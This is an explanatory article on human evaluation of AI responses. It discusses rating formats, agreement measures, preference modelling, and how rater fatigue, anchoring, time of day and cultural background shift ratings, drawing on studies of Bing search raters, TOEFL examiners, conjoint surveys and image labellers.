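# Rater fatigue, batch size and cultural background in human evaluation of AI responses

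## How people rate AI answers and how ratings go wrong

In human evaluation of AI responses, people called raters (research papers also say annotators, labellers or judges) read a chatbot's answers and record a verdict on each. Developers and researchers collect thousands or millions of these verdicts, mostly from paid crowdworkers and the staff of contracting firms. They use them to compare models, train new ones and find out whether a model behaves safely. The verdicts depend on the raters as well as the answers. Someone in the fifth hour of a shift may read less closely than in the first, and people who grew up in different countries may disagree about whether a joke is offensive. Separating the effects of workload and background from the quality of the answers takes some vocabulary and a little statistics.

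### Formats and uses

The simplest rating format is a score. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to rate the overall quality of AI outputs from 1 to 5, by whatever criteria the workers thought important. A separate group answered yes or no for each of ten possible faults, such as factual error, repetition and refusal to answer.

People use the same rating scale differently, which is a well-known weakness of scores. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which concerns aesthetic judgements rather than chatbot answers, reports average scores from 2.30 for the harshest rater to 3.65 for the most generous. One rater gave the extreme scores of 1 or 5 to 10% of the items, and another gave them to 81%. If raters like these score different items, those scored by the generous rater will look better than they are.

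Comparing answers avoids much of this. The rater sees two answers and picks the better one, and the recorded choice is called a preference label. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, rankings based on paired choices resembled one another more closely than rankings based on scores did. Raters still had personal habits, though. Some never called a tie, while one did so in about a quarter of cases.

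*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models of that name, describes how Meta collected more than a million comparisons of model responses. For each comparison, a rater wrote a prompt, read two responses from different variants of the model, and had to choose one. The rater then marked the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (also used for "unsure"). In the safety part of the project, raters also labeled the responses for safety. Both responses were safe in 47% of the pairs, both were unsafe in 35%, and only the preferred response was safe in the remaining 18%. In other safety projects, raters see a whole conversation and judge whether it is safe.

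To rank models, an evaluator averages each model's scores or calculates how often raters prefer its answers. In a safety test, the evaluator calculates the share of answers or conversations that raters mark unsafe. In training, the developer uses the labels to train a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which answers people will prefer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get higher predicted scores, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

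AI models now do some of this rating. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, an AI model supplied the preferences in most of the popular datasets for one common family of training techniques. But human labels remain a standard reference for checking AI judges. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), for instance, scores each AI judge by how often it matches five human raters.

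### Items, batches, sessions and campaigns

An item is a single answer, pair of answers or conversation to be rated. A batch is the set of items a rater receives as one assignment. A session is a stretch of rating without a long break, and a campaign is the whole period over which a project collects ratings, often weeks or months. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) gave three students seven batches of 500 tweets each in a campaign that lasted from March into May. A student who spread one of those batches over four evenings would have finished it in four sessions.

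A long session, a large batch and a long campaign may wear raters down in different ways. Attention can flag within an afternoon and recover overnight, but boredom with the whole project may last longer. A finding about the effects of working for several hours is therefore weak evidence about the effects of working for several weeks.

Published work often uses these terms loosely, especially "batch size". In *Llama 2*, a batch can mean either the human comparisons that arrived in a given week or the 512 pairs that the reward model processed in one training step. The 512 pairs are unrelated to any rater's workload, and a weekly batch may combine the work of any number of raters.

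### Agreement

When several people rate the same item, the natural check on quality is whether they agree. Raw agreement flatters them, since people who clicked at random would also agree some of the time. Chance-corrected measures take this into account. The formula that Abdulmumin and colleagues use, due to Randolph, is

kappa = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where P is the observed agreement and k is the number of labels on offer. With more than two raters, P is the share of rater pairs that chose the same label, averaged over the items. If two of three raters say "negative" and one says "neutral", one pair in three agrees. Random clicking among k labels produces an agreement of 1/k, so kappa is 0 at that level and 1 when everybody always agrees. The three students had five labels, which puts chance agreement at 0.2. An observed agreement of 0.81 then gives 0.61/0.8, or about 0.76, which is the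 overall figure for their dataset. By Randolph's convention, a kappa of 0.75 or more is "excellent" and one below 0.40 is "poor".

Other measures estimate chance agreement differently, and the choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. Cohen's kappa takes account of how often each rater uses each label. Suppose two raters each mark 50 out of 1,000 answers unsafe, and only 5 answers appear on both lists. They agree on 910 answers, nearly all of them safe. With two labels, Randolph's formula gives 0.82. Cohen's gives about 0.05, because two people who each flagged 50 answers at random would agree on about 905. Abdulmumin and colleagues had a fair reason for choosing Randolph's version, since it does not lower the score when most items fall into one category. But a safety test is meant to find the rare unsafe answers, so Cohen's kappa is the better measure there. A third measure, Krippendorff's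 alpha, is also 0 at chance level and 1 at perfect agreement, but its values are not interchangeable with those of the other two either.

Raters can show only moderate agreement even when they judge quality similarly. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, six people compared 120 pairs of answers. The researchers excluded one rater who agreed less with the rest, and the remaining five reached an alpha of 0.47. In 63% of their disagreements, one rater called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, Cohen's kappa averaged 0.68. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how close two answers must be to count as a tie.

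High agreement does not prove that the ratings are right, because raters can agree by making the same mistake. Hosking and colleagues measured good agreement among crowdworkers on every type of fault, from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals (on another chance-corrected scale, Gwet's AC1). In a second experiment, they told the models to answer either assertively or cautiously, hid that instruction from the raters, and carefully checked 300 examples for each type of fault themselves. The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found, and the shortfall was larger for assertive answers. Crowdworkers saw more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers saw fewer. The researchers concede that their own checks are not strictly unbiased, but the pattern is hard to explain unless a confident tone misled many raters in the same direction.

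### From choices to scores

Preference labels are choices, and a ranking or a reward needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score s and sets the probability that A beats B by the logistic function of the difference between the scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. With a difference of 1, the higher-scoring answer has a 73% probability, and with a difference of 2, it has 88%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a high score means only that an answer tends to be preferred to its competitors, which may all be bad.

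To rank models, a statistician gives each model one score and looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. A reward model instead computes a score from the text of the prompt and the answer. In training, the penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice, so confident wrong predictions receive large penalties. Meta modified this penalty to require a wider score gap for pairs in which raters had marked one answer "significantly better". In *Llama 2*, the resulting helpfulness model predicted the rater's choice in 80.7% of such pairs on Meta's own helpfulness test, but in only 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better" or "unsure", where random guessing would score 50%.

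*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of the theory, lists two limits of the model that bear on who the raters are. First, people's preferences can be circular, as when they prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for brevity and C to A for tone. No set of scores can reproduce such preferences. Second, raters differ. If A wins 60% of the time, everyone may lean slightly towards A, or 60% of people may strongly prefer A while 40% strongly prefer B. A single score difference of about 0.4 fits both cases equally well. The review cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that paired choices alone cannot recover the mix of rater types, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers.

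### Random error and shared error

Suppose that 60% of a population prefers answer A to answer B, and that a company picks 10,000 people independently at random and collects one label from each. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true share, is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 10,000, or about 0.0049. That is about half a percentage point. With 100 people it would be about five points. Chance differences in who is picked and occasional misreadings in either direction average out as the number of labels grows.

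Now suppose that something makes every rater five percentage points more likely to choose A. For example, A might be the longer answer, and hurried raters might mistake length for quality. The company's estimate will then settle at 65%. Collecting more labels will only make this wrong estimate more precise, narrowing the margin of error from half a point with 10,000 labels to a twentieth of a point with a million. In Bradley-Terry terms, the gap between the scores widens from 0.41 to 0.62, and the reward model learns to score longer answers higher.

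The layout of a rating task can change the ratings. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Beck and colleagues asked people whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Raters found hate speech in 41.3% of the tweets when both questions were on one screen, 46.6% when the hate speech question came first, and 39.3% when it came second. Using only one of these layouts would have produced a stable figure, with no sign that another layout gives a different one. Testing the finished model may not reveal the problem either. Beck (2025) points out in *Improving Annotation Quality* that performance figures cannot expose an error that runs through both the training data and the test data.

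In a comparison task, careless rating adds random noise and also shrinks the measured gap between two models. Suppose careful raters would prefer model A's answers in 60% of pairs. If raters chose by coin flip on a tenth of the pairs, the expected result would fall to 59%, and if they did so on half, it would fall to 55%. Collecting more labels of the same quality will not restore the original margin. A safety test may suffer more, because raters who have stopped reading may fall back on the most common label, usually "safe", which lowers the count of unsafe answers.

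The labels are probably not independent either, since raters at one contracting firm share instructions, hours and often a region. A standard correction, the design effect, divides the number of labels by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of labels in each cluster and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through an example with clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, which gives a divisor of 20.9. With that divisor, the 10,000 labels above are equivalent to about 480 independent ones, and the standard error grows from half a point to 2.2 points. The 0.1 is illustrative, since nobody has directly measured the correlation among preference raters. Correlation of this kind widens the uncertainty around the estimate but, unlike a shared tendency, does not by itself shift the estimate.

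### Passing states, lasting backgrounds and honest disagreement

A tendency that raters share can come from a temporary state, such as tiredness, hurry or distress, or from a lasting background trait, such as culture, first language or age. To see the effect of state, a researcher compares the same person's ratings early and late in the work, ideally on similar items. To see the effect of background, the researcher compares people from different groups on the same items, at similar points in their work. If a firm gives every night shift to its office in one country, an apparent difference between countries may be a difference between shifts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk include state in the Bradley-Terry model, so that a rater's preferences vary with working conditions.

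As a first guess, it is reasonable to count the effects of a rater's state as error and the effects of background as legitimate disagreement, but background may also lead to errors. Beck describes a study of US residents in which people whose first language was not English marked significantly fewer English tweets as hateful than native speakers did. Some of them may have missed slang or sarcasm, which would be a mistake by their own standards, while others may have understood every word and disagreed about what counts as hateful. The labels look the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes further evidence, such as asking the raters for their reasons or explaining the slang and asking again.

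Whether a rater who disagrees with the others is wrong depends on the question. If raters are checking whether an answer gives the correct boiling point of ethanol, there is a true label, and anyone who disagrees with it is wrong. There may be no single true label for whether a joke demeans someone, so the project has to choose between keeping the disagreement and settling it by majority vote. Sometimes the designers decide in advance which judgements count. Meta, for example, excluded from its safety data any pair in which the rater had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed that people will also prefer safer responses. One dataset can contain both ambiguous cases and rater errors. Abdulmumin and colleagues regard the line between negative and neutral tweets as ambiguous in Setswana political talk, where people often criticise indirectly, but they also find signs of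 careless labelling late in the annotation campaign.

### Satisficing

The usual explanation for reduced effort comes from survey research. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that rating is much like filling in a web survey. They borrow a model in which a careful respondent understands the question, searches memory for relevant information, forms a judgement, and fits that judgement to one of the options. Each of these four steps takes effort, and satisficing means cutting them short to give an answer that is good enough to move on. Herbert Simon introduced the idea in 1956, and Jon Krosnick applied it to surveys in 1991.

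Survey researchers have documented several shortcuts that respondents take. Some choose the same position in every row of a grid (straightlining), and some say yes to everything. Others learn that a "yes" brings follow-up questions and start answering "no". A rater of AI answers can take similar shortcuts by skimming both responses, picking the one with tidier formatting, and not checking the facts. Hosking and colleagues expect this because fluency is easy to see, while factual accuracy takes work to verify. Beck reports more direct evidence from a task in which people reviewed labels that they believed an AI had suggested. They were less likely to correct a label when flagging the error also meant they had to supply the right value.

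Rating tasks are only partly like surveys. Eckman and colleagues note that a survey asks many different questions and then ends, while a rating task repeats much the same judgement and often lets the rater decide when to stop. The repetition could make fatigue worse, and letting raters stop could make it harder to detect, because the most tired raters would drop out and the later ratings would come from the people who mind the work least.

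Satisficing is harder to measure than to describe. *Cascading Biases* (2022), a study of people writing reading-comprehension questions, used how long they spent relative to the length of the text and how much they typed. Both measures are indirect. Raters may grow bored over a long task, but practice also makes them faster and may make them more accurate. If a rater's time per item halves over a campaign, the rater may have mastered the guidelines or stopped reading, and timing alone cannot distinguish the two. Including items with known answers, or repeating some early items near the end, gives better evidence.

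## Search raters at Microsoft Bing: scores that drift with time

The largest body of evidence on how ratings change over a working day comes from web search. Search companies pay people to judge how well web pages answer a query, then compare two versions of a search engine by averaging the judgements, much as AI developers compare two chatbots. In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) examined judgements that Microsoft had routinely collected for its search engine, Bing. They had access to hundreds of millions of judgements, and their analyses of time and fatigue each use several hundred thousand.

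### Raters, labels and sessions

Bing's raters saw a query and a web page and rated the page bad, fair, good, excellent or perfect, considering qualities such as authority, recency and fit to the topic. The researchers converted these labels to scores from 0 to 100, with 25 points between adjacent labels.

The raters had read tens of pages of guidelines and passed a test before starting. Bing kept checking their scores against those of other raters and specialist auditors, and it paid by the hour, so nobody earned more by hurrying. Thomas and colleagues expect larger effects among raters with less training and more reason to rush, which is a sensible guess.

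They defined a session as a run of labels from one rater with no break longer than an hour, so a 90-minute lunch would split a day's work into two sessions. Other cut-offs, from 30 minutes to several hours, made little difference to the conclusions. Within a session, raters saw queries and pages in random order from those available at the time, so pages near the end should be no better, on average, than pages near the start.

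Raters differed from one another far more than any of them drifted. Their estimated starting levels ran from 7 to 79 points, and the middle half of raters spanned 13 points. This could create a false drift. If generous raters tend to work longer sessions, the labels from late in sessions will come mostly from them, and the average will rise even if no individual changes. To avoid this, the researchers used a mixed-effects model, which gives each rater a separate baseline. In its simplest form:

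score = overall level + rater's own offset + b × time in session + error

The slope b then depends mainly on comparing raters with themselves. Some problems of this kind remain, because raters partly choose when to stop. If people quit early on days when the pages annoy them, their long sessions will fall more often on good days.

### The size of the drift

Scores rose by 1.09 points per hour of a session or, measured by label count, by 0.013 points per label. Both figures measure much the same drift, so they shouldn't be added together. They match at a pace of about 84 labels an hour, or one every 43 seconds.

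The expected rise is about 2.2 points by the end of a two-hour session. After 100 labels it is 1.3 points, equivalent to a rater moving one page in 19 up by a single step. A supervisor watching the rater would not notice so small a change. But two versions of a search engine usually differ by a few points at most, so a drift of this size could hide a real improvement or produce a false one.

During a session, the difference between consecutive scores also shrank by 0.016 points per label, and each label took about 0.16 seconds less than the one before.

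### Less effort or more skill

Thomas and colleagues think the raters were putting in less mental work. A page on the right topic looks adequate at a glance, and its faults appear only when someone checks who wrote it or how old it is. A tired rater who skips those checks will finish sooner and give more pages the same good score. Practice would also make raters faster, but it wouldn't obviously make randomly ordered pages seem better. The researchers mention one other possible explanation, that the interface may have made the buttons for good scores easier to click. But those buttons were just as easy to click at the start of the session, so they could explain the rising scores only if raters came to rely on them more.

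Speed is the weakest part of this case. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) found that people rating machine translations became faster by 0.17 seconds per passage under one method and 0.20 under another, close to Bing's figure, and attributed the change to learning. Faster ratings can also be better. *Crowdsourcing Relevance* (Maddalena, 2017) describes four experiments in which limiting the time search raters had for each page improved quality.

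The growing similarity of scores is ambiguous too, because raters who are learning to use the scale make fewer random errors, which also reduces the scatter. The argument for reduced effort therefore depends mostly on the upward drift. That drift was steepest around 8 am and 5 pm, but it reversed between about 10 pm and 4 am, when scores fell the longer people had been working. If tired raters assume that a page is fine, scores should rise most steeply at night. Perhaps exhaustion makes people harsh rather than lenient. Thomas and colleagues suggest only that fatigue may be combining with other effects.

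Two checks would help explain why scores rise during the day. The first is whether accuracy falls during a session. Bing's platform includes items with predetermined answers, but the researchers use them to study people who switch between tasks and don't report how accuracy on them changes within a session. Without that, the late scores might be too generous or the early ones too strict. The second check is to compare the end of one session with the start of the next, because raters should recover from tiredness overnight but keep any skill they have gained. The researchers leave effects across sessions to future work. Reduced effort is still the better explanation of the rise, but the data don't establish it, and the earlier crowdwork studies that Thomas and colleagues cite found that boredom and fatigue had mixed effects on quality.

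### Hours, weekdays and a festival

Time of day affected scores more than session length did. Scores were highest in the morning and early afternoon and lowest between 2 and 6 am, and hourly averages ranged from 3.8 points below the overall mean to 2.7 above it. The pattern held in a mixed-effects model, so it was not just the result of different people working at night. Thomas and colleagues suggest mood as one cause, citing studies in which people smiled less overnight and posted more cheerful tweets at some hours than at others. Fatigue is another possible cause.

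The day of the week had a smaller effect, with scores ranging from about 1.0 point below the mean to 1.2 above. Raters generally gave higher scores early in the week, but the pattern differed by country. Raters in the United States gave much higher scores at weekends, those in China showed a smaller weekend increase, and those in Spain gave very low scores on Mondays. A researcher who compared Spanish and American raters using only Monday's labels would get a different result from one who used the whole week's, and could easily mistake the Monday result for a lasting cultural difference in strictness.

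In the most dramatic case, in April 2021, a daily Bing measure that normally varied by about 0.1 points fell by nearly 1.5 almost overnight. The researchers traced the drop to labels from a few days, especially those from raters in a small number of countries. They knew of no change in the rating system, the workload or the search engine that could explain it. When they collected new labels, the score returned to normal.

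A major religious festival, observed by many people in most of the affected countries, started as the scores dropped. Fasting, broken sleep and altered routines might have changed how raters judged pages. The researchers call this theory plausible but impossible to prove, since they could not interview the raters. The only evidence is the timing, which would fit anything else that happened in those countries that week equally well. The new labels show that the drop came from the rating process and not from worse search results.

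### When random order helps

Suppose a company mixes pages from an old and a new search engine at random and has people rate them in two-hour sessions. Pages from each engine are equally likely to come up late in a session, so the drift adds about 1.1 points to both averages and doesn't change the expected difference between them. Chance will put slightly more of one engine's pages in the second hour, but with 10,000 labels per engine, this typically changes the difference by only about a hundredth of a point.

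The averages are still higher than a fresh rater's. This matters when measuring an absolute figure, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that raters mark unsafe. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of rhetorical habits in research papers, has an example. One rater marked 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. Because the items came in random order, the shift affected all groups of papers alike, so comparisons between groups are more reliable than either percentage.

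Random order can't help if the two systems' pages were never in the same pool. An experimental search engine often returns pages that nobody has rated, so the company collects new labels for those pages and reuses old labels for the rest. The reused labels may be hours, days or years old. In the worst case, raters score the old engine's pages in the early morning and the new engine's at midday, and the new engine gains as much as 6.5 points without being any better.

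Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, encountered this problem when evaluating AI-written text. They had crowdworkers rate 200 story fragments by human writers on three different days, with new workers each time. On a five-point scale of relevance to the prompt, the human stories averaged 3.71, 3.71 and 3.46. In a separate task, stories by GPT-2, an early language model, averaged 3.44, which was well below the human average on two of the days and almost equal to it on the third. When workers rated both kinds of story together, the human stories averaged 3.49 and the GPT-2 stories 2.70, a much wider gap.

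Each day had different workers, so the experiment can't show whether the day or the people caused the scores to differ. Time of day is an unlikely cause, because all the tasks started at the same time on weekdays. The cause hardly matters for anyone choosing between two models, because a baseline from a separate round of rating is unreliable either way.

Some evaluations of AI answers are now designed to account for this. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), each participant rated 620 answers from ten models and was told to rate no more than 60 per session. The study used a balanced Latin square, a design that spreads each model's answers evenly across positions in the sequence. Any remaining fatigue should then affect the scores of all ten models about equally.

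### First labels and neighbouring items

Anchoring is the tendency to judge something against an earlier value. In another set of more than 300,000 Bing labels, sessions that opened with a "bad" label had 9% more "bad" labels afterwards than usual and 14% fewer "perfect" ones. After an opening "perfect", further "perfect" labels were 47% more common than usual, and only "fair" did not follow the pattern.

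These figures prove little on their own, because a harsh rater will often start with "bad" and keep giving that label. The better evidence is that the match fades quickly, whereas a harsh rater's habits would last all session. The second label in a session was the most likely to repeat the first, the third was less likely to, and the match fell to chance level some time after the tenth. Anchoring that fades so soon also can't explain a drift that continues for hours.

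Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz (2015), in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*, tested anchoring in an experiment with 400 Bing queries. For each query, one group of raters judged only a target page, while two other groups judged a different page first and then the same target. Raters were more likely to label the target good or perfect if they had just given the previous page that same label, but they were less likely to call the target bad after a bad page.

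An earlier experiment by Scholer and colleagues had found the opposite pattern. Raters who began with 20 high-quality documents gave lower scores to the next 28, and raters who began with poor ones gave higher scores. Shokouhi and colleagues argue that the two results are compatible because a single page creates an expectation about the next one, while a long run of good pages raises a rater's standard. One rater in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) described something like the second process, saying that texts seemed less subjective when they followed several highly subjective ones.

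Randomising the order once is not enough to remove these effects. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, studied ratings of machine translations in batches of 100, where at least 15 people rated each batch in the same random order. They fitted the model

score = β0 + β1 × previous score + β2 × quality + noise

where β1 is zero if the previous item has no influence. For quality, they used the average score from many raters. Among careful raters β1 was 0.03, a small but statistically significant pull towards the previous score. Among workers whose ratings had failed the quality checks it was 0.19.

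A translation that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than a translation that followed a poor one. Averaging the scores of 15 raters reduced this difference only to 0.12, because all of them had seen the same preceding translation. The effect averages out if each rater has a separate random order. Sequence effects also vary with the task. Mathur and colleagues found that workers tended to avoid repeating their previous answer in two tasks with two possible answers, the format of many safety ratings.

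Among the careful translation raters, the pull weakened from 0.044 in the first third of the batch to 0.015 in the last, apparently because they were still settling on a scale early on. The English teachers who rated stories for Karpinska and colleagues also said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle. A researcher who treats the early ratings as the standard will therefore mistake some of this settling for fatigue.

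*Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports further results from Beck's experiment with AI-suggested labels. People who saw three wrong suggestions at the start were only slightly more prone to overcorrect later, and the researchers think even this difference may be spurious.

Among studies of harm judgements, *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck et al., 2024) is the closest parallel to Bing's drift. It estimated how hate speech ratings change with the number of items a person has already completed. As at Bing, later ratings were more lenient, with raters becoming less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive. The effect was small but statistically significant. Fatigue could explain it, but so could a shift in standards, because a mild insult may look harmless after several vicious ones.

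### From web pages to AI answers

Bing's figures don't apply directly to chatbots. If the 43-second estimate is about right, the raters judged pages quickly, while a long AI answer may contain a dozen claims to check. Raters would save more time by skipping those checks, which could make the drift larger, but they would also rate fewer answers in an hour, which could make it smaller. The Bing data can't show which effect is larger.

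When a rater compares two answers side by side, growing leniency should benefit both and largely cancel out, though careless choices would still shrink the measured gap. Position on the screen can also influence the choice. Thomas and colleagues showed 1,000 untrained raters two pages of search results that differed only in background colour, white versus a hard-to-read neon green. Raters preferred the green page 32% of the time when it was on the left and 21% when it was on the right. Among experienced raters, the left position gave an advantage of only about 2%.

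The other answer on the screen also has some effect on scores. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), a study of AI translations, an output scored about half a point lower on a 100-point scale when a stronger model's output appeared beside it. That effect at least reflects relative quality, whereas a preference for the answer on the left is pure error. Swapping the sides at random keeps that error out of the model rankings, but individual preference labels will still contain it.

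Familiarity may also raise scores. Bing's raters gave a page about half a point more for each time they had already seen its website. A chatbot with a recognisable style might gain in the same way over a long campaign, and random order would not remove the advantage if raters saw its answers more often than its rivals'.

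## Speech examiners, survey takers and crowd workers under longer workloads

Thomas and colleagues found that scores drift within a session, but drift alone doesn't show that raters are getting worse. Showing that requires a measure of quality and, ideally, control over how much work each person does. Three groups of researchers have come close to meeting these requirements. One put language examiners on different schedules and found that they did worse on longer ones. Another gave survey takers 30 choices in a row, and a third followed people who labelled images for months. Both found that performance hardly changed.

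### Examiners on four schedules

In the speaking section of the TOEFL iBT, a test of English as a foreign language, candidates record their answers and trained raters score the recordings. Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014), in *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters*, divided 72 of these raters among four schedules that differed in shift length (total scoring time in a day) and session length (time spent scoring without a break). The raters scored about 14,000 recordings from four speaking tasks.

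Of these recordings, 5,446 already had "true" scores, so the researchers could measure accuracy directly. This is the check that the Bing analysis lacked.

Accuracy was high overall, but raters with shorter shifts or sessions were on average more accurate, consistent and productive than those with longer ones. Raters who worked a six-hour shift split into three two-hour sessions were the most accurate and consistent.

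The TOEFL raters on longer schedules did worse work and, surprisingly, also got less done. People who cut corners usually speed up, as Bing's raters did, so this looks more like a loss of concentration than a decision to make less effort. The material may also matter, since a recording is harder to skim than a web page.

Huang (2023), in *Modeling Rating Order Effects Under Item Response Theory Models for Rater-Mediated Assessments*, reports that quality fell over longer periods even when raters had brief breaks. In a follow-up survey, most raters reported low confidence in their scores and lapses of concentration later in the session.

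Reports of tiredness would be weak evidence without the accuracy figures, because people can feel tired without performing worse. *Test length and cognitive fatigue* studied people taking a test rather than marking one. It compared versions of the SAT, a US college admissions test, lasting three and a half, four and a half and five and a half hours. People felt more tired the longer they worked, but their average performance was better in the longer versions than in the shortest.

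If the raters in the TOEFL experiment were divided evenly, each schedule had only 18 people, so a few unusually good or bad raters could noticeably change a schedule's average. Comparing averages also can't show at what hour quality begins to fall.

*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* found that evening raters in a large school assessment were slightly less accurate than daytime raters, although evening shifts were shorter. The study suggests that evening raters had less uninterrupted time and practice, and that some may have arrived tired from another job. Because it relies on existing records, it can't separate these explanations. But even if a company limits shifts to four hours, some of its raters may have already worked eight hours elsewhere.

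### Becoming stricter, or just less steady

Fatigue could make a rater steadily stricter or more lenient, or it could make the rater's standard wobble without moving it in either direction. Huang proposes a statistical model for each case. In both, the rater applies a constant standard up to some change point. In the steady version, the rater's severity on item l after a change point c is

severity = d + g × (l − c)

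where d is the starting severity and g is the change per item. In Huang's example, a rater with a starting severity of 1 has 100 people to score, changes after the 70th and becomes stricter by 0.02 each time. Severity is then 1.02 for the 71st person and 1.60 for the last. Greater severity lowers the odds that the rater gives the higher of two neighbouring scores. In the simplest form of the model, someone who would have had an even chance of the higher score from the fresh rater has about a 35% chance if scored last.

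In the other model, severity after the change point varies randomly around its old value. Some people are rated more leniently and others more harshly, but the average does not change.

In AI evaluation, raters who grow more lenient would bias a chatbot's average score, while raters who become inconsistent would mostly add random noise. Either change, or both, could explain why TOEFL raters were less accurate on longer schedules.

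### An essay study with an unclear order

Essays resemble chatbot answers more closely than recordings do, and one essay study reports a very large effect. Mahshanian and Shahnazari (2020), in *The effect of raters fatigue on scoring EFL writing tasks*, asked four English teachers in Iran to score and comment on the same 28 student essays, which took about three hours without a break. On a 0-to-9 scale, the average score rose from 4.69 in the first group of four essays to 7.00 in the last, while comments fell from 21.6 to 14.3 per essay. Three of the four teachers said that fatigue had made them more lenient.

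Whether the scores support this depends on which essays are in the first group. The paper describes that group both as the first four essays and as essays 1 to 4, but only two teachers worked from essay 1 to essay 28. The other two worked from 28 to 1, so they reached essays 1 to 4 last. If the groups follow the essay numbers, each one mixes early and late scoring equally. Fatigue would then largely cancel out, and the rise would mostly mean that the higher-numbered essays were better.

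If the groups follow the order of scoring, the design is much stronger, because the first and last groups contain the same eight essays and the same four teachers, as do the second and sixth groups, and the third and fifth. Gradual fatigue should produce a larger rise in scores over a longer gap, but scores rose by 1.9 points between the third and fifth groups, which were about eight essays apart, and by only 0.5 between the second and sixth, which were about 16 apart.

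The study also had no comparison group that took breaks, and some interview questions offered fatigue as the explanation, so it is weak evidence for either reading. *Raters' fatigue and their comments during scoring writing essays*, by Mahshanian, Eslami Rasekh and Ketabi, does not look like independent support, because it describes four teachers with the same ages and years of experience as the study's raters, scoring 28 essays on the same topic.

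Mahshanian and Shahnazari also discuss earlier experiments that found no effect of fatigue. In 1955 Bendig had students rate their preferences for about 20 minutes, which is hardly long enough to tire them. In a 2011 study by Drave, three raters scored 400-word essays on screen over four hours. The raters reported fatigue, but their scores showed no sign of it. With only three raters, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

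### Thirty choices between candidates

The conjoint experiment, used in political science, is the task most like choosing between two AI answers. People choose between profiles whose features the researchers vary at random. Political scientists usually ask each person for only a few choices, partly because they worry that people will stop paying attention. Between February and May 2015, a team tested whether this happens by asking each person for 30 choices.

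The team ran five experiments with a total of 4,921 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and a sixth with 1,613 people from a survey company. Each screen showed a table comparing two imaginary candidates for US president on four to 20 attributes. These always included education and party, and the others ranged from religion and views on abortion to favourite sport.

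The researchers measured how strongly the attributes influenced people's choices, because there is no correct choice between imaginary candidates and so no mistakes to count. Their measure, the average marginal component effect, is the change in the probability of choosing a candidate when one attribute changes, averaged over all the random combinations of the others. Someone who clicks without reading will pick candidates regardless of education or party, which pulls both effects towards zero. If a tenth of respondents started clicking at random, an effect of 26 percentage points would shrink to about 23.

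The effect of education was 18.6 points on the first screen, 15.2 on the second and 14.0 on the thirtieth. The effect of party was 26.3, 23.8 and 23.3 points on the same screens. Each estimate has a standard error of about one point, so the changes after the second screen are too small to distinguish from chance.

A second measure, the share of variation in choices that education and party together explained, showed the same pattern. It fell from 0.104 on the first screen to 0.079 on the second, and then only to 0.075 on the last. Because this share shrinks with the square of the effects, random clicking by an extra 3% of respondents could explain the whole decline between the second screen and the last.

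The researchers concluded that satisficing is not a serious problem within 30 choices, because the influence of the attributes stayed stable after the second screen. The only clear drop came after the first choice, which is much too early for tiredness to be the cause. People may have read the first table with unusual care. The survey company's respondents showed the same stability. Very few of the Mechanical Turk workers quit before the end, so bored people dropping out can't explain the result in that group.

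The method detects random clicking better than it detects shortcuts. If by the twentieth screen someone is looking only at the candidates' parties, the measured effect of party will stay strong or even grow, although that person is ignoring most of the information. Few people can have done this here, because the effects of education, age, military service and policy positions also held up.

The same goes for chatbot comparisons. If raters stopped checking facts and always chose the longer answer, their choices would be at least as predictable as before. A researcher who tested only for predictability would conclude that the raters were still paying attention.

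The team also warned that less experienced respondents, or people comparing something more complicated than candidates, might tire sooner. Thirty rows of policy positions and personal facts take far less reading than 30 pairs of long answers.

### Months of labelling images

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2017) followed people over much longer periods. It used about nine million contributions by Mechanical Turk workers to Visual Genome, a large collection of labelled images. Over nine months, 2,674 workers described parts of images. 2,179 workers wrote questions and answers about images over three months, and 3,913 voted on whether question-answer pairs were correct. Some workers did more than one of these jobs.

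In each job, the busiest fifth of the workers completed around 90% of the tasks. The busiest 1% of the description writers worked an estimated 45 eight-hour days on average. If people become careless after doing a job for a long time, most of a dataset like this could be affected.

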